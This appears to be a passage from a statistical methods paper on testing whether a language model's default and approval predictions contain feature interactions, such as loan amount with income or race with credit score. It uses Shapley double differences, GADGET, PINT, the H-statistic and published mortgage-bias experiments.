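Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) came closer in *TabSHAP*. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters on census and heart-disease records and measured how its output changed when they removed details from the prompt. They calculated attributions only for single factors, arguing that these are the main requirement for auditing tables, and listed the lack of interactions as a limitation.

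Chaudhary and colleagues collect up to 800 outputs per person. With 13 or 14 factors, a model with all the pairs has about 100 terms, so these outputs are probably enough to estimate pairwise interactions. But they convert each output into a measure of its similarity to the full prediction, which would create false interactions. If one factor adds 0.4 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.4, removing either one changes the prediction and lowers the similarity, while removing both restores the prediction and the similarity. The factors would therefore appear to interact even though their effects are additive. Anyone reusing the data to estimate interactions would have to convert the original probabilities to log-odds instead.

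## How to run a more reliable check

PRISM's averages compared different people, so small cells, unequal incomes and other differences between borrowers could all have affected them. A more reliable check is to give each borrower every combination of loan and income, and ask the language model about each version.

### Four versions of each borrower

The researcher should fix the scale, the reference instance, the cells and the wording of the prompt before sending queries. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the version that gives the most striking result. For the loan case, log-odds and the typical borrower that Nan and colleagues used are reasonable choices of scale and reference instance. The cells should use exact values, such as loans of $10,000 and $30,000 and incomes of $60,000 and $120,000, rather than bands.

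The model should answer with a probability to the nearest percentage point or finer, because a score from 1 to 10 is too coarse. Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so they need a rule, such as replacing them with 0.5% and 99.5%. Reporting the result in both log-odds and percentage points will show whether it depends on the scale.

The next step is to draw, say, 100 real borrowers and make four copies of each record, one for each combination of loan amount and income. Everything else in the record, including interest rate and credit score, stays the same, so each cell contains the same 100 people and the cells differ only in loan amount and income.

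Some details are calculated from the loan or the income, such as the monthly payment, which has to change with the loan. The debt-to-income ratio is harder to handle. If the income doubles and the ratio stays at 0.35, the borrower's debts must have doubled too. If the debts stay the same, the ratio falls to 0.175, and the measured effect of income includes the effect of the lower ratio. Either choice is defensible, but it should be the same for every borrower.

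Some combinations will be implausible, such as a $30,000 loan to someone earning $60,000 who already spends most of it on debt. The researcher can set a rule in advance for flagging these, for example flagging any combination with no similar loan in the data, and report the results with and without them. When excluding a flagged borrower, the researcher has to remove all four copies, or the cells will no longer match.

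### Two double differences that must agree

The researcher then computes the Shapley values of both factors for every copy. In the running example, where the log-odds are −1.5 + 0.4L − 0.4I − 0.2LI, the four cells correspond to L = 1 or −1 and I = 1 or 0:

| Loan | Income | Log-odds of default | Shapley value of loan amount | Shapley value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $120,000 | −1.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
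| $10,000 | $120,000 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 0 |

When the loan goes from small to large, its Shapley value rises by 0.6 at the higher income and 0.8 at the lower, so its double difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Income's Shapley value falls by 0.2 at the higher income and doesn't change at the lower, so its double difference is also −0.2. The model's log-odds rise by 0.4 at the higher income and 0.8 at the lower, so their double difference is −0.4, twice that of either Shapley value.

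The two Shapley results agree for any model and any number of factors, as long as the other details stay fixed and the Shapley values are exact. This follows from the equal-division rule. In the loan's double difference, every component without income is the same at both incomes and cancels. In income's double difference, every component without the loan amount cancels. Both calculations leave only the components that contain loan and income together:

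double difference = ½ D(loan, income) + ⅓ Σ D(loan, income, k) + …

Here D is the double difference of a component, and k stands for each other factor in turn. The model's own double difference contains the same terms without the fractions. The Shapley double difference is therefore exactly half of the model's if factors interact only in pairs, and a different share if larger groups interact.

Unequal results point to noise in the replies, too few background sets, or cells that don't match. Equal results are less informative if the researcher reuses the model's saved answers for both factors, because exact Shapley values computed from one set of answers will always agree, even if some of the answers are wrong.

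Income has a Shapley value of zero at $60,000 because that is the reference income, so its double difference only compares the two high-income cells, as in PRISM's check.

Double differences also remove one false interaction that comes from inferring missing factors. In the earlier example with correlated factors and no interaction, the loan's Shapley value falls from 0.3 to 0.2 as income rises. For a loan one standard deviation below average, it falls by the same amount, from −0.3 to −0.4, so the double difference is zero. With three or more factors, double differences can fail to remove the false interaction, so a reference instance is still safer.

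### Error ranges and trial runs

Each borrower has one double difference, and the result is the average of these differences. To get an error range, the researcher draws 100 borrowers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each borrower's four copies together, and averages their double differences. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the error range.

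Repeating the queries separates noise in the replies from real differences between borrowers. An identical prompt may produce the same answer every time, so it also helps to change the order of the details and run some of the queries on another day. The choice of background sets also adds error. Using the same sets for all four copies reduces this error, as does pairing each random order of the factors with its reverse, which puts income before the loan in exactly half of the orders.

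Before trusting the result, the researcher can test the procedure by replacing the language model with a formula and leaving everything else unchanged. The formula −1.5 + 0.4L − 0.4I has no interaction, so it should give double differences of zero. The running example should give −0.2 for both factors.

The trial should include the language model's answer format. On a scale from 1 to 10, the four probabilities in the running example (15%, 11%, 25% and 13%) become scores of 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the model's double difference is zero instead of −0.4. For the formula with no interaction, raising the constant from −1.5 to −1.0 gives scores of 3, 1, 4 and 2, which produce a false double difference of 0.37. Averaging over borrowers with different starting risks should reduce such errors, and the trial will show by how much.

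### Asking about the four combinations directly

A researcher who only wants to know whether the language model's predictions contain the interaction can skip Shapley values. They can instead ask the model for the probability of default for each of the four copies, convert the answers to log-odds and take the double difference. This gives the full −0.4 in the running example and needs no reference instance or background sets.

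With 100 borrowers and ten repeats, the direct test takes 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 evaluations. The Shapley version with ten background sets takes 16,000, because each of the 400 records needs ten pairs of evaluations for each of the two factors.

The Shapley version is also less precise. When a background set for the loan amount leaves out income, the model receives the same two rows whether the borrower earns $60,000 or $120,000, so those evaluations add noise but can't reveal the interaction. If all replies have independent errors of the same size, the average of the two Shapley double differences from 16,000 evaluations is about as noisy as the direct result from 4,000, but the effect it measures is only half as large. Matching the direct test's precision relative to the size of the effect would take about 16 times as many evaluations as the direct test.

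The Shapley version needs fewer prompts than the direct test because PRISM's table format fits 20 evaluations into each prompt. It needs 800, while the direct test needs 4,000 if each record has its own prompt, or 1,000 if each borrower's four copies share one. But putting the four copies in one prompt reveals what the researcher is varying, and the model may answer more consistently than it would for separate applicants. Separate prompts are closer to how a lender would use the model.

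The Shapley version is still needed to test whether the attributions themselves reflect the interaction, and its result can be compared with the direct one. If the model's own double difference is −0.4 and the interaction involves only the pair, each factor's attributions should show about −0.2.

### Searching for interactions with GADGET

Comparing four combinations requires someone to already suspect a particular pair of factors. A quick way to check whether the loan amount interacts with any other factor is to measure its effect twice for each borrower, once with every other factor at its reference value and once with the borrower's real values. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that two such effects can differ only because of interactions, provided that both measurements treat missing factors in the same way. In the running example, the two effects are 0.4 and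 0.2 for the borrower who earns $120,000 and wants $30,000, so the loan amount interacts with at least one other factor. The check takes four predictions per borrower, but it can miss interactions with opposite signs because they can cancel.

Herbinger and colleagues' 2023 method, GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects), can help identify which factor is responsible. One version starts by varying each borrower's loan amount over, say, ten values while holding everything else fixed, which gives a curve of predicted log-odds for each borrower. Subtracting each curve's average from that curve removes differences in overall risk. If the loan amount has no interactions, the curves are then identical.

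GADGET measures how far the curves lie from their average. It then tries splitting the borrowers in two at different values of each of the other factors, and keeps the split that leaves the curves most alike within the two groups. It can split those groups again in the same way, like a decision tree. For 100 borrowers and ten loan amounts, computing the curves takes 1,000 evaluations, and trying different splits needs no further evaluations.

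In one simulation, the outcome rose by 3 for each unit of one factor when a second factor was positive, and fell by 3 otherwise. GADGET split the cases where the second factor was −0.003, close to the true threshold of 0, and this removed 98% of the variation between curves. When GADGET used Shapley values instead of curves, the slopes in the two groups were 1.5 and −1.5, half their true size. Recomputing the Shapley values within each group gave the correct slopes of 3 and −3.

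Recomputing matters more when several factors interact at once, because Shapley values give less weight to interactions among larger groups. In a simulation with interactions of up to four factors, GADGET without recomputing went beyond the first division in only 10% of runs on an XGBoost model, compared with roughly 90% for the other versions.

Strong correlation can also make the check split on the wrong factor first. When the two interacting factors had a correlation of 0.9, the version with curves did this in 30% of runs on a neural network. Its curves included combinations that hardly ever occurred in the training data. The Shapley version made this mistake in 3% of runs. A version based on small changes around each case's real value never did, so it may suit loan records with closely related details.

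Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. GADGET divided defendants by age and then by number of previous crimes. The gap in predicted risk between African-American and Caucasian defendants was slight on average, but it appeared larger among people over 32 with many previous crimes and among younger people with few.

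### Whether the variation could be chance

GADGET will usually find some division that makes the curves a little more alike, even if they differ only by chance. Herbinger and colleagues therefore designed PINT, a permutation test to run before GADGET. PINT shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which breaks any link between the factors and the outcome. It then retrains the model, measures how much each factor's effects vary, and repeats the process, for example 100 times. A factor counts as interacting if its effects varied more in the original model than in 95% of the shuffled runs.

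In simulations with no real effects, PINT wrongly flagged a factor about 5% of the time, the intended rate. As a real interaction grew stronger, PINT's detection rate approached 100% and false alarms almost disappeared.

PINT did worse when one factor nearly equaled a transformed version of another. The true formula multiplied the first factor by the exponential of the second, and a third factor was almost equal to that exponential. PINT flagged the third factor too often, although the formula didn't contain it. Herbinger and colleagues think the model had probably learned to use the third factor as a shortcut. If so, PINT was right about the model even though it was wrong about the formula, and a test of how a language model behaves needs to be right about the model.

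PINT can't be applied directly to a language model because it requires retraining the model on shuffled loans, which nobody is going to do. A workable substitute is to fit a formula without interactions to the model's answers, add random errors as large as the variation between repeated replies, and round the results the way the model's answers are rounded. Running the whole check on many sets of these artificial answers shows how large a double difference, or how good a GADGET division, could arise by chance alone.

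### Friedman's H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a simpler summary in 2008, which expresses interaction as a share of the variation in the model's predictions. For a factor j, such as the loan amount, it is

H² = Σ (f − fⱼ − f₋ⱼ)² / Σ f²

where f is the prediction for a borrower, fⱼ is the average prediction for that borrower's loan amount across everyone's other details, and f₋ⱼ is the average prediction for that borrower's other details across everyone's loan amounts. All three are centred on zero, and the sums run over borrowers. Without interactions, fⱼ and f₋ⱼ add up to f, and H² is zero. Oh describes a version for pairs, which gives the share of a pair's joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained.

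For the four cells of the running example, H² is 0.04/0.56, or about 7%. If neither factor had a main effect, H² would be 100%, however weak the interaction was. H² also doesn't show whether a high income makes large loans safer or riskier.

Herbinger and colleagues point out that there is no agreed H-statistic value at which an interaction counts as strong. In one of their simulations, even a factor with no influence on the outcome and no correlation with the others had an H-statistic above zero. The calculation also takes a lot of computation with a language model, because combining each of 100 borrowers' loan amounts with every borrower's other details requires 10,000 evaluations.

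### Race and credit score in mortgage applications

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied a language model's inputs directly, much as described above. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, every one stating a different combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or refuse each version and choose an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. Race and credit score are easier to vary than loan amount and income because no other figures in the application are calculated from them.

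The model treated Black applicants worse on average, and the gap was wider at lower credit scores. The table shows how much it changed with each extra 61 points, one standard deviation of the scores in the experiment:

| Outcome | Black applicants compared with white, at an average score | Change per 61 extra points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, in percentage points | −8.5 | +4.8 (0.5) |
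| Approval, in log-odds | −1.11 | +0.17 (0.12) |
| Interest rate, in percentage points | +0.35 | −0.11 (0.01) |

The interaction in approvals is clear in percentage points but not in log-odds. The model approved 96% of white applicants, so at high credit scores there was little room for a gap. The log-odds coefficients imply that the gap in approval rates grows from 7.3 percentage points at an average credit score to 13.2 at a score 61 points lower. If the gap in log-odds stayed constant, the gap in approval rates would still grow to 10.7 percentage points, so more than half of the increase comes from measuring the gap in percentage points rather than log-odds.

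Bowen and colleagues call their log-odds results "qualitatively identical" to the main ones, which is true of the average gap but not of the interactions. The gap in approvals also widened with the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, by 6.3 points per standard deviation, but in log-odds this change was −0.006, with a standard error of 0.195. The log-odds analysis is less precise, partly because it doesn't compare copies of the same application with each other. After accounting for the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, the interaction with credit score rises to 0.27, a little over twice its standard error. Interest rates are better evidence that the model's treatment of race depends on credit score, because they averaged about 4.5%, well away from both ends of the permitted range.

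The same design showed no gap between men and women and no interaction between gender and credit score. This is reassuring because a design that created false interactions would probably have produced one there too.

Repeating the experiment changed the results more than expected from the standard errors. Three months later, with the same prompts and the temperature still at zero, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points, and the interaction in interest rates had shrunk from −0.11 to −0.06. Changing the prompt to tell the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the interaction in interest rates to about −0.04.

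Bowen and colleagues tested seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models had a wider racial gap at lower credit scores, but the pattern varied. Llama 3 8B approved everyone, so its approvals couldn't show any interaction. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about Black applicants, so the cells no longer matched. A check on loans and incomes should therefore count refusals in each cell. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

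### Whether real defaults show the same interaction

Everything so far concerns the language model's predictions. Only records of which borrowers defaulted can show whether a high income really makes large loans less risky.

Bowen and colleagues also looked at outcomes for 1,000 mortgages with known repayment records. About 10% of the borrowers had fallen at least 30 days behind. The rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, with a standard error of 4.2 points. They describe this as similar loan performance, but the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7 points lower to about 9 points higher. They did not test whether the racial gap in missed payments changed with credit score, so we don't know whether the model's interaction also appears in real outcomes.

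None of the results described so far shows whether loan amount and income interact in LendingClub's actual defaults. Pratama and Tseng's credit model is weak evidence that they do, because it used a different dataset and the evidence rests on one factor's importance. That factor, the model's most important, was the loan as a share of income. An extra $20,000 raises that share by 33 percentage points for someone earning $60,000 but by only 17 points for someone earning $120,000. If the log-odds of default rise linearly with the share, a larger loan raises them half as much at the higher income, as in the running example.

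LendingClub's records are large enough for a proper test. With about 1,800 loans in each of the four cells and default rates like those in the running example, a double difference of −0.4 would be three times its standard error. PRISM's sample of 300 loans is far too small, because the standard error would be almost 0.5 even if the loans were divided evenly among the cells. Adding more defaulters at random leaves the double difference in log-odds unchanged on average, so the sample's deliberately high share of defaults would not be a problem in itself.

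The harder problem is that LendingClub didn't assign these loans at random. Its records of defaults cover only the loans it made, and people on lower incomes may have needed an otherwise strong application to borrow $30,000. If so, large loans to them would look safer than they would be for a typical person on the same income, which could hide a real interaction. Comparing borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan lengths would help, but it couldn't correct for anything the lender knew that isn't in the public data.
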